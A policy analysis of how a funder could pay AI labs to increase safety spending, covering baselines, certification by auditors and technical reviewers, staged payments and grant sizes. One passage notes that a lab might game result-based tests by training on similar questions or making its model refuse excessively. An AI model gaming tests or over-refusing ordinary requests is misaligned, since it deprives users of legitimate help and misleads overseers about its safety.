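| Product-improving computing in the base year | Baseline without it | This year without it | Increase | Grant at 25% of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $90 million | $90 million | nothing | nothing |
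| $25 million | $75 million | $90 million | $15 million | $3.75 million |
| $40 million | $60 million | $90 million | $30 million | $7.5 million |

In the top row, the lab spent the whole reported increase of $30 million on computing that also improved the product. In the bottom row, spending on that computing stayed the same and the lab added $30 million of other safety work. The reported total rises from $100 million to $130 million in both cases, so the funder can't tell them apart without reclassifying the base year's spending.

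Mixing the definitions could be expensive. If the funder used the strict baseline of $60 million but accepted the lab's broad figure of $130 million for this year, it would calculate an increase of $70 million and pay $17.5 million. If it used the broad baseline of $100 million and this year's strict figure of $90 million, it would pay nothing, even to the lab in the bottom row.

The $90 million is probably still too high, because the $50 million for staff includes the pay of those who ran the $40 million of computing that the funder excluded. If ten of the 50 researchers did this full time, a consistent rule would remove another $10 million. The funder would have to make the same correction to the base year, but the lab may not have recorded who worked on which run that year. The funder would therefore do well to agree on the definition with the lab early, and to test it on a finished year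 before promising any money.

### Paying for results instead

A funder could avoid most of this accounting by paying for the results of safety work, as the Kresge Foundation did with its bonuses for green buildings. AI labs have begun to admit outsiders who could judge those results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study or test AI models, assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring.

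A grant that covers a share of safety spending pays a lab more for spending more, whatever the spending achieves. If one lab builds a good safeguard for $20 million and another spends $60 million on one that works equally well, a 25% grant would pay the first lab $5 million and the second $15 million. The second lab would get the same $15 million even if its safeguard didn't work at all.

Paying labs for passing tests rewards whatever the tests detect. A lab could train its model on similar questions, or make it refuse so many requests that it rarely gives dangerous or useful answers. It could earn the grant on the tests that Ren and colleagues criticised by making its model more capable. Tests for dangerous abilities have the opposite flaw, since a lab with a weak model may pass them without doing any safety work.

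Counting safeguards is simpler than measuring spending, but a lab could install a classifier and set it to block almost nothing. The funder would need outsiders to attack the safeguard and record how often they got through. Even then, the funder would be paying only for protection against the attacks those testers thought of.

Results are also a poor measure of research. A team might spend two years on a method for reading a model's internal workings and learn only that it doesn't work. That finding could save other labs the same effort, but it wouldn't pass a test based on results. Experts also disagree about which successes matter. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubted the value of research into models' inner workings because "detection is not prevention".

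A funder that wants more research should therefore pay for spending under a strict definition, and accept that some of the research will fail. For safeguards, it would do better to pay a fixed bonus once outside attackers have tried and failed to get past them. The bonus would need a repeat test some months later, because users may have found a way around the safeguard by then.

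## Who certifies the figure

A lab that reports $130 million of safety spending is asking a funder to believe that it spent the money and that the work fits the contract's definition of safety. The funder may also want to know whether the work was any good. An accountant can check the spending, but judging whether the work fits the definition requires someone who understands AI research. There is no agreed test of the work's quality.

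The accountant's part is mostly routine. An accountant could trace the lab's salaries and outside payments to bank records, and multiply logged chip hours by the contract price. These checks would not show whether the work was about safety.

To check whether computing jobs meet the definition of safety spending, a technical reviewer would have to read project plans, code and results, and there may be thousands of jobs. The reviewer could instead check a random sample weighted by size. If 10 of 100 sampled jobs don't meet the definition, the best estimate is that 10% of the $60 million the lab claimed for computing, or $6 million, shouldn't count. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be from about $2.5 million to $9.5 million.

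If the grant pays 25% of spending above a baseline, that uncertainty could move the payment by about $0.9 million in either direction, and checking 400 jobs would halve that amount. If the grant is a fixed $15 million for reaching $130 million in spending, the same 10 jobs would cost the lab the entire payment, so it would have good reason to dispute each one.

Sampling error favours the lab about as often as the funder. A reviewer who always gives the lab the benefit of the doubt is a bigger problem, because checking more jobs doesn't remove the bias.

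As for quality, a funder could follow ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan for federal AI regulation. The plan separates checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually do the checking, but the government would always make the judgement, because that judgement affects what future rules should require. A funder could likewise decide which kinds of research are worth paying for when it writes the definition, so that the certifier only has to apply it.

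### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep a reviewer honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories with high pollution potential must hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. Independent teams repeated the measurements and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

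Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were probably skipping readings.

The system already had several safeguards that reformers usually recommend. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, team members needed technical qualifications, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants still chose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work.

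The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a two-year trial of a different system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

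Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly on plants assigned to it by lot than on plants that had hired it.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution the most.

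Higher pay alone doesn't seem to explain the auditors' honesty. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but the researchers estimated that actually doing the work cost an extra 26,000. They introduced the other changes as a package, so they couldn't separate the effects of each, and they argue that each part needs the others. Repeat checks would achieve little if lenient auditors still won more clients, and drawing auditors by lot wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the measurements.

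Safety spending would be harder to certify this way. Two honest reviewers can disagree about whether an experiment counts as safety research, whereas a second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney with the same equipment. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, and choosing auditors at random offers less protection when there are only three or four candidates and all of them want to work with the lab again.

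### The candidates

| Certifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab, subject to audit | Complete | Knows the work best | None until an auditor arrives | Lowest |
| The funder's staff | Only what the contract gives them | Varies; few funders employ both accountants and AI researchers | Independent of the lab, but with their own interest in the result | Staff time |
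| An accounting firm | Used to confidential financial records | Can confirm payments but not classify research | Professional rules, though the client usually pays | Ordinary professional fees |
| A specialist AI evaluator | A few have read unpublished lab documents | Can classify research; little experience with company accounts | Needs the labs' goodwill and may share donors with the funder | High, because qualified people are scarce |
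| A government institute | Tests some models before release | Strong technical staff in the best cases | Independent of both sides, though open to political pressure | Public money |

Letting the lab certify itself would follow NEH's procedure, but without donors who could later confirm the claim.

The funder's staff aren't neutral either. They might prefer a low figure because it saves money, or a high one because it lets the funder announce that its grant worked. A lab would also hesitate to show unreleased research to a funder that gives money to its competitors.

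An accounting firm could carry out agreed-upon procedures. The lab and funder write a list of checks, such as tracing 50 salaries to bank payments, and the firm reports what it found without giving an overall opinion. This suits a grant because nobody has published an accounting standard for safety spending. The firm can report that 49 of the 50 salaries matched, but it can't vouch that $130 million is the right total.

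The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which seems the obvious specialist, is a think tank that develops standards and tools. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that "we're not trying to be the auditors exactly," though AVERI plans some pilot audits.

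AVERI's finances also show how hard it is to find a certifier with no ties to the funder or the labs. No donor provides a majority of its money, but one donor is Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that could plausibly offer a challenge grant. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered AVERI free credits for using their models.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, has more experience inside the labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models. METR examined the company's methods and evidence. It also read an unredacted version of a safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. A spending certificate would need the same kind of trust, because an outsider would have to read confidential records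 and vouch for a public summary. But METR was assessing a risk, so it had no reason to ask what the work had cost.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in late 2025, compared with 21 to 50 staff at METR. It also publishes more about its methods than most government testers. It could probably classify safety research well, but checking a private grant to an American company would be an odd use of British public money. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had far fewer resources.

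Whoever certifies the figure will have to trust the lab to a large extent. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet technically feasible and say the best current audits reach only the lowest. A certifier today could find a mislabelled job but might not detect logs fabricated by a determined lab.

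They also warn that evaluators who need a lab's permission to see its next model may soften their findings. A specialist that depends on this access has much the same motive as the auditors in Gujarat, even if the lab pays it nothing.

### What the Illinois audits will cover

Illinois will soon require large AI developers to hire outside auditors under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. California and New York had already regulated these companies, but without requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

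The audits that Illinois will require won't cover safety spending. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed the framework for managing catastrophic risks that the Act requires. The framework must address ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of unreleased models and internal governance, but the size of the safety budget isn't one of them. A lab could therefore pass whether it spent $10 million or $500 million on safety.

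A developer must comply with its own framework, so the audit may be able to cover spending. A lab that wrote a $130 million spending commitment into its framework would apparently have to show the auditor that it had kept it. Breaking the commitment could bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, the lab could drop the commitment by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

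A grant contract could still copy much of the Act's wording. Under the Act, the auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The lead auditor signs a report that describes the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the developer publishes a redacted copy.

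But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The ban on paying for a good result doesn't stop the developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with another contract, as plants in Gujarat did.

### Federal proposals and the shortage of auditors

Several proposals would extend outside audits nationwide. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" and that large developers would have to hire one. These organisations would audit compliance with the draft's transparency rules, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the audit and transparency requirements as a separate bill, according to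 the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The labs have made similar suggestions. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for annual audits of compliance with safety requirements. It also calls for CAISI to certify technical assessors and give grants to new assessment organisations. Anthropic wants developers to engage independent evaluators and also supports government testing. These audits and evaluations would examine how a company manages risk rather than how much it spends.

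ARI's plan would come closest to producing a figure that a funder could use. Each quarter, developers would tell the government what share of their computing went to research that AI carries out by itself, divided into four categories. One category is safety, evaluation and oversight, and the public would see a summary of it. The regulator could send an accredited firm to check a filing against the lab's internal records. The figure would omit research by people, but the firm would have to learn how to sort a lab's computing by purpose, a skill that a grant certifier also needs.

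Certifying the figure depends on auditors who mostly do not exist yet. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". ARI agrees that there is no healthy market. Brundage and colleagues estimated that in late 2025 only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

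Khan points out that the US has only about five frontier labs, so the government could examine them itself and avoid the conflict of interest in a company paying its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. ARI would start with government examiners and add private firms only once the regulator had certified that enough good ones existed. Khan's argument is persuasive for a legal requirement, but a private funder can't order a government agency to check its grant.

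The shortage should be less severe for a grant than for a safety audit. Deciding whether an experiment meets a written definition takes research experience, but the reviewer doesn't have to break into a model or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A university researcher who has trained language models could do it after some preparation. It is harder to find reviewers who don't hope to work at the lab one day.

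### An arrangement that could work

A funder could copy Gujarat's method of appointment and Illinois's confidentiality rules. Before the grant year begins, the lab and the funder would approve a list of accounting firms and a longer list of individual technical reviewers. An outside administrator, such as a law firm, would then choose one accounting firm and several reviewers at random. Individual reviewers would work better than organisations, because there are too few specialist organisations for random selection to make much difference. Anyone who had recently worked for the lab or taken money from the funder would be ineligible.

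The funder would deposit a fixed fee with the administrator in advance, so neither side could cut it after an unwelcome finding. Suppose the accounting firm charges $300,000, and reviewers charge $600,000 for spending five hours on each of 400 jobs at $300 an hour. Rechecking a fifth of the jobs adds $120,000, bringing the total to just over $1 million. That is about 14% of a $7.5 million grant and 7% of a $15 million one, so small grants may not be worth certifying this carefully.

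The accounting firm would see payroll records, invoices and computing logs. The reviewers would see plans, code and results for the jobs in their sample, on the lab's premises if the lab insisted. They wouldn't need access to the model. The administrator would have to draw the sample from the complete logs, since a lab that chose its own examples could hide the doubtful ones.

The reviewers should also classify jobs from the baseline year, mixed in with the new ones and with the dates removed. This limits how much the funder overpays if the reviewers are lenient. Suppose the lab claimed $40 million of computing in the baseline year and $60 million this year, and the reviewers wrongly accept 10% of each. They overstate the first figure by $4 million and the second by $6 million, but the increase by only $2 million. At a 25% rate, the funder overpays by $500,000. If the reviewers had been lenient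 only about the current year, it would have overpaid by $1.5 million.

A second reviewer would recheck 20% of the jobs without knowing the first reviewer's answer. If a reviewer had knowingly passed ten jobs that didn't qualify, the chance that none would be rechecked would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Paying a bonus for agreement, as Gujarat did, would be riskier here because reviewers could learn to guess a colleague's answer on borderline jobs instead of using their own judgement.

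The certificate should give the accepted total for staff, computing and outside payments in both years, along with the amount the certifiers rejected and the margin of error. It should also describe the methods, list the reviewers' ties to either side and disclose any records the lab refused to show. It wouldn't have to name projects. Publishing it would let outsiders compare the figure with the lab's other claims about its safety work.

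The lab would get a couple of weeks to correct factual mistakes, such as a job the reviewers attributed to the wrong team. If it still objected to a classification, a third reviewer would decide, again without knowing the earlier answers, and the contract would make that decision final. Work the lab couldn't document wouldn't count, because only the lab can keep the records.

The contract also needs a rule for late certificates. OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. Khan objected that the check would then fail whenever the agency was busiest, and suggested a limited extension instead. An extension suits a grant too, because automatic payment would reward a lab for being slow to provide its records, and cancelling the grant would punish the lab for a reviewer's delay.

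Who pays for a mistake should depend on who caused it. If the lab supplied false records, it should return the overpayment and cover the cost of a new review. If the certifiers did the agreed work and the error was within the published margin, the payment should stand, because the funder accepted that margin when it chose the sample size.

Negligence by a certifier is harder to deal with. ARI argues that private verifiers shouldn't have legal immunity when others rely on their work, but an individual reviewer or a nonprofit with 30 staff couldn't repay $15 million, and few would accept the job if they were liable for that much. The contract could require insurance up to a fixed limit, say $2 million, and leave the funder to bear any loss above that. This would cover the $1.5 million overpayment in the example, but not a $15 million grant paid because a careless reviewer put the lab just over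 the threshold.

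## Paying a lab in stages

Paying in stages splits the risk between the funder and the lab, because the lab collects part of the grant each time it proves part of the spending. If the funder waits for a single certificate at the end of a two-year grant, the lab carries all the risk. A lab that has to add $60 million of safety spending to collect $30 million gets nothing if it ends up $1 million short. If the funder paid the $30 million on signing, it would carry the risk instead and would have to recover its money if the lab lost interest.

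### A four-stage schedule

Suppose a funder offers the example lab $30 million over two years. The funder pays $1 for every $2 of certified safety spending above a fixed baseline of $100 million a year, or $50 million per half-year.

| Half-year stage | Lab's safety spending | Amount above baseline | Payment | Grant still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56 million | $6 million | $3 million | $27 million |
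| 2 | $64 million | $14 million | $7 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $66 million | $16 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| 4 | $74 million | $24 million | $12 million | nothing |

A lab that meets every target spends an average of $130 million a year. If it gives up after stage two, the funder has paid $10 million for $20 million of extra spending. If the funder had paid everything in advance, it would have to recover $20 million.

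The fixed baseline keeps the arithmetic simple, but if the lab's safety budget would have grown by 15% a year anyway, the grant would have caused only about $13 million of the $60 million.

The unpaid money gives the lab a reason to keep complying. The example lab gets 60 cents of value from each extra dollar it spends on safety, and the grant adds 50 cents, so each dollar returns $1.10. After the last payment, the return falls to 60 cents, and the lab would do best to cut its safety budget back to $100 million.

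Holding some money back wouldn't help much. Keeping spending at $130 million for a third year would cost the lab a net $12 million, which even the whole last payment would only just cover. After the grant ends, only what the lab can't easily undo remains, such as tools its researchers have already built.

Half-year targets also create a loophole. The lab could spend $36 million in the first half of year one and $64 million in the second, then $26 million and $74 million in the two halves of year two. Its yearly spending would stay at $100 million, but it would collect $7 million for stage two and $12 million for stage four. The funder can close this loophole by testing total spending since the grant began, so that stage two requires $120 million over the whole first year.

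### When the lab misses a target

In stage two, the lab certifies only $10 million of the required $14 million. It receives nothing for that stage under an all-or-nothing rule and $5 million under a pro rata rule. Under a carry-forward rule it also receives $5 million, and it can still receive the other $2 million if it makes up the missing spending in stage three. In the table, the lab meets all its other targets.

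| Rule | Stage two payment | Total grant if the lab never makes up the $4 million | Total grant if it does so in stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | nothing | $23 million | $23 million |
| Pro rata | $5 million | $28 million | $28 million |
| Carry-forward | $5 million | $28 million | $30 million |

The all-or-nothing rule gives the lab the strongest reason to finish, since the last $4 million of spending would bring in $7 million. But a lab that realises halfway through a stage that it will fall short has good reason to stop spending, or to postpone it until the next stage, when it would count. A dispute over a few computing jobs could also determine whether the lab receives the $7 million.

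The pro rata rule avoids both problems, but it gives the lab no reason to make up the shortfall after the stage ends. Under carry-forward, the lab can certify $20 million in stage three instead of $16 million and receive $10 million. A late delivery of chips or a slow search for researchers then delays part of the payment but doesn't reduce the total.

Without a limit, though, carry-forward would let the lab delay all $60 million of spending until stage four and still collect the full grant, which would defeat the purpose of the stages. Letting the lab carry a shortfall into the next stage only would be a reasonable compromise.

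### Four certificates instead of one

Each round of the certification described earlier would cost just over $1 million. Four rounds would take about 14% of the grant, and the first would cost a third of the $3 million payment it released. The funder could have accountants check every stage but bring in technical reviewers only at the end of each year, which would cut the total cost of certification to about $2.6 million. The payments for stages one and three would then be provisional until the reviewers had seen the work.

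That saving has a drawback, because early technical reviews would let the funder and the lab settle arguments about the definition while most of the money was still unpaid. Even with a full review at every stage, a certificate might take three months to prepare. The lab would then be halfway through the next stage before it learned that reviewers had rejected a project, and it might already have spent more on that project.

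Each stage also takes up the time of the funder's staff, who have to read the certificate, discuss any shortfall and approve the payment. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. It has been simplifying its procedures, and it approved a $10 million grant just 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Four rounds of certification would be a big change for a funder working at that speed.

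### Resolution's conditional $52 million

Coefficient Giving attached a condition to part of its largest AI safety grant. The recipient, Resolution, is a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The organisation was weeks old when it announced the grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

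This arrangement suits a new organisation whose growth is hard to predict. The guaranteed money lets Resolution offer jobs and buy computing time straight away. If Resolution can't find enough good researchers, Coefficient Giving can use the remaining third elsewhere instead of leaving it in Resolution's bank account.

The announcement gives no hiring target, deadline or method for deciding whether Resolution has met the condition. A vague test may work between a nonprofit and its only funder, which approved the grant within six weeks of their first conversation. A lab and a funder that trusted each other less would need to put the test in writing.

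The grant is also weak evidence that conditions change behaviour, because Resolution already wanted to hire and doesn't have to put in any money of its own. The condition mainly tests whether Resolution can use the extra money.

### SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to make a much larger conditional investment of up to $40 billion in the frontier lab OpenAI. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out payments of $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. To get the full second payment, OpenAI had to complete a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the set of rules for dividing a company's profits among the people and organisations with a claim on them.

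If OpenAI had missed the deadline, the December payment would have shrunk to $10 billion, halving the total to $20 billion. SoftBank planned to have other investors provide up to $10 billion of the full $40 billion, so its own share would have fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could then have looked for other investors to fill the gap.

OpenAI announced on October 28 that it had finished restructuring. SoftBank paid the rest of its share on December 26, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors contributed $11 billion, slightly more than planned, which brought the total to $41 billion.

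OpenAI met the condition and SoftBank paid in full, but OpenAI already wanted to restructure when SoftBank made its offer. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. That month OpenAI also raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). SoftBank's deadline was about nine months earlier than theirs and put more money at stake, so it may have sped up the restructuring.

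SoftBank's condition covered the division of profits, and the safety terms came from regulators. OpenAI's original plan would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business, but OpenAI dropped that part after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Jennings agreed not to object only after OpenAI committed that the new company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board also kept the power to halt a model's release.

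In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions to the two attorneys general. OpenAI could have replaced an investor, but it could hardly ignore the officials who oversee charities in their states. SoftBank's deadline may have strengthened the officials' position, because a long dispute could have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

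The case therefore shows that a frontier lab will accept a large conditional payment, and meet the condition, when it already wants to do what the condition requires. It doesn't show that money can make a lab do something it would otherwise avoid. SoftBank's condition was also easy to check, since a change in a company's legal structure leaves a public record.

SoftBank's next $30 billion investment in OpenAI had no comparable condition. SoftBank scheduled three payments of $10 billion for April, July and October 2026, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Staging payments by date alone spreads out the investor's costs but doesn't require the recipient to prove anything new.

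### Whether the lab can rely on the promise

A lab that hires researchers in stage one needs to know that the funder will still be paying in stage four. The chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as new data centres came into use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said this was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). The companies replaced the plan with a single $30 billion investment, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

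Amazon made a firmer promise to OpenAI in February 2026. It invested $15 billion first and agreed to add $35 billion if OpenAI reached a milestone, which the public version of the contract leaves out, or moved to sell shares to the public. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon would have five business days to pay after the milestone was reached. Either company could ask a court to enforce the deal, damages couldn't exceed the unpaid amount, and the promise would expire at the end of 2028.

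The contract also let Amazon pay early. By the end of July, Amazon had paid the full $35 billion although OpenAI had met neither condition, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. Early payment is fine for an investor that wants more shares, but a lab that expects its funder to pay regardless has little reason to meet a spending target. A challenge grant should therefore require the funder to pay when the certificate arrives and prevent it from paying earlier.

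A lab can't rely on the funder's accounts to show whether the money is available. Under the US rules explained in KPMG's *FASB clarifies how not-for-profits and others account for grants and similar transactions* (2018), a gift is conditional if the recipient must overcome a barrier before it is entitled to the money, and the funder has a right to take the money back, or be released from its promise, if the recipient fails. A matching requirement can be a barrier, but a routine annual report can't. If there are several barriers, the recipient must overcome all of them.

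Neither side can record a conditional gift before its condition is met, even if success looks likely. In the example, the funder would record a $3 million expense when the lab met the stage one condition, instead of $30 million at signing, and the lab would record its income the same way. The rules don't specifically require funders to disclose conditional promises, so the other $27 million might not appear anywhere in the funder's accounts.

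Escrow would give the lab better protection. The funder would deposit money with an outside party, such as a bank, which would pay the lab on receiving the certificate and otherwise return the money to the funder. This would prevent a reversal like the one Colorado State University suffered when NEH terminated its grant. But it would also tie up $30 million that the funder could use for other grants. The funder could instead deposit only the next stage's payment, which would tie up at most $12 million, and sign a binding contract to cover the later stages.

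### Withholding and clawback

A funder that withholds money until it sees proof can keep the money if the proof never comes. With a clawback, the funder has already paid and has to discover the problem, prove it and collect from a company that may dispute the claim. A frontier lab could at least afford to repay $30 million, unlike a museum that has spent its grant on new galleries.

Paying in stages lets the funder correct many mistakes without a clawback. Suppose technical reviewers find at the end of the first year that $4 million of the spending certified in stage one didn't qualify. The funder has overpaid by $2 million and can subtract that from the stage two payment. If reviewers find the mistake after stage four, the funder has no later payment to reduce.

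Clawback is a clumsy way to deal with an ordinary shortfall, so the funder could leave part of the last payment in escrow until the final technical review. The funder could save clawback for false records, which may not be discovered for years.

A clawback lets the lab use the money straight away. The clawback can also give the funder bargaining power instead of a refund. In OpenAI's 2024 funding round, for example, some investors had the right to renegotiate their terms if the company missed the restructuring deadline, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*.

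### Models released before the audit

Even a certificate issued on time may arrive too late to affect a particular model. Suppose the lab releases a model at the end of March. If auditors examine each calendar year and take three months after it ends to do so, they issue the certificate a full year after the release. If they examine each half-year instead, and still take three months, they issue it six months after the release.

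The delay does little harm to long-term research that isn't tied to any one model, but it matters much more for tests and safeguards, which are most useful before the public can use a model. Carry-forward could reward the lab for doing this work late. A lab that released a model with $4 million of testing unfinished could complete the tests in the next stage and still collect the $2 million.

Testing before a model's launch therefore needs a separate payment with its own deadline. The contract could list the tests and the computing hours they require, and the funder could pay only if a technical reviewer confirmed before the launch that the lab had finished the tests. The reviewer could check a short list against the lab's computing logs much faster than accountants could total six months of spending. But the lab could still launch the model without finishing the tests, and would lose only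 that payment.

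## Whether the payment would change what a lab does

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, is less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, or about $185 million a day.

A grant that is small compared with a lab's revenue can still change the lab's plans. It only has to cover the lab's net cost of extra safety spending, which was 40 cents per dollar in the earlier examples.

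### How large the payment would have to be

The table applies that reasoning to labs of three sizes, each raising its safety spending by 30%. Labs don't publish their safety budgets, so these are assumptions.

| Lab | Safety budget | 30% increase | Smallest useful grant if the lab values an extra dollar at 60 cents | Same, at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $1 billion | $300 million | $120 million | $240 million |
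| The earlier example | $100 million | $30 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| Small | $10 million | $3 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |

A grant of $160 million would persuade the large lab in one case but not in the other. The large lab may also have costs that don't appear in its safety budget. If the extra work delayed a new model by a month, and a lab of Anthropic's size lost 5% of that month's revenue as a result, the loss would be about $280 million.

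A $1.2 million grant would be enough to persuade the small lab, but the careful certification described earlier would cost almost as much, so the funder would have to accept a rougher check.

Nonprofits respond to much smaller sums than AI labs do. FAR.AI, a research group, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than twice what the funder had given it over the previous four. A match of $5 million a year would be over a fifth of the recommended yearly support, but Anthropic takes in that much about every 40 minutes.

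### Who could pay

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and building up the field this year, compared with $168 million in 2024. Persuading five large labs at $120 million each would take $600 million, more than half of that $1 billion. At $240 million each, it would take $1.2 billion, which is more than the full $1 billion.

Much more money may be on the way, but most of it comes from the labs' own success. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since gone public. It has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a charitable fund that it wholly owns, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).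 It also matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, at 3-for-1 for longer-serving staff and 1-for-1 for newer ones. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion at $95 a share. Anthropic's seven founders have also promised 80% of their own shares, though those pledges aren't binding.

This money would be least dependable in an AI crash, when a funder would most need it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely frontier labs were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One gave an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that established funders such as Jaan Tallinn also hold a lot of AI-related investments. A crash would therefore shrink funders' wealth just as labs were looking for budgets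 to cut, and a funder halfway through a staged grant might struggle to make the remaining payments.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most money. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to New York Times reporting in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year. It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI, but The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that it hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money.

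The OpenAI Foundation would be a poor judge of whether OpenAI had earned a grant. All but two of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the foundation's plans for its safety programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If it paid OpenAI $100 million to use freely, its stake would in principle rise in value by about $26 million. NEH's challenge grants excluded money from a recipient's own foundation, and a grant from the foundation to OpenAI would be a similar internal transfer.

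Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, is one of the two independent directors. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The foundation could apply that standard by letting an outside body set the condition and choose the certifier, but its directors would still decide whether to offer the money.

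A government could afford to pay every lab, as it would under ARI's tax credit. It could also simply require labs to do the work, which an outside funder can't.

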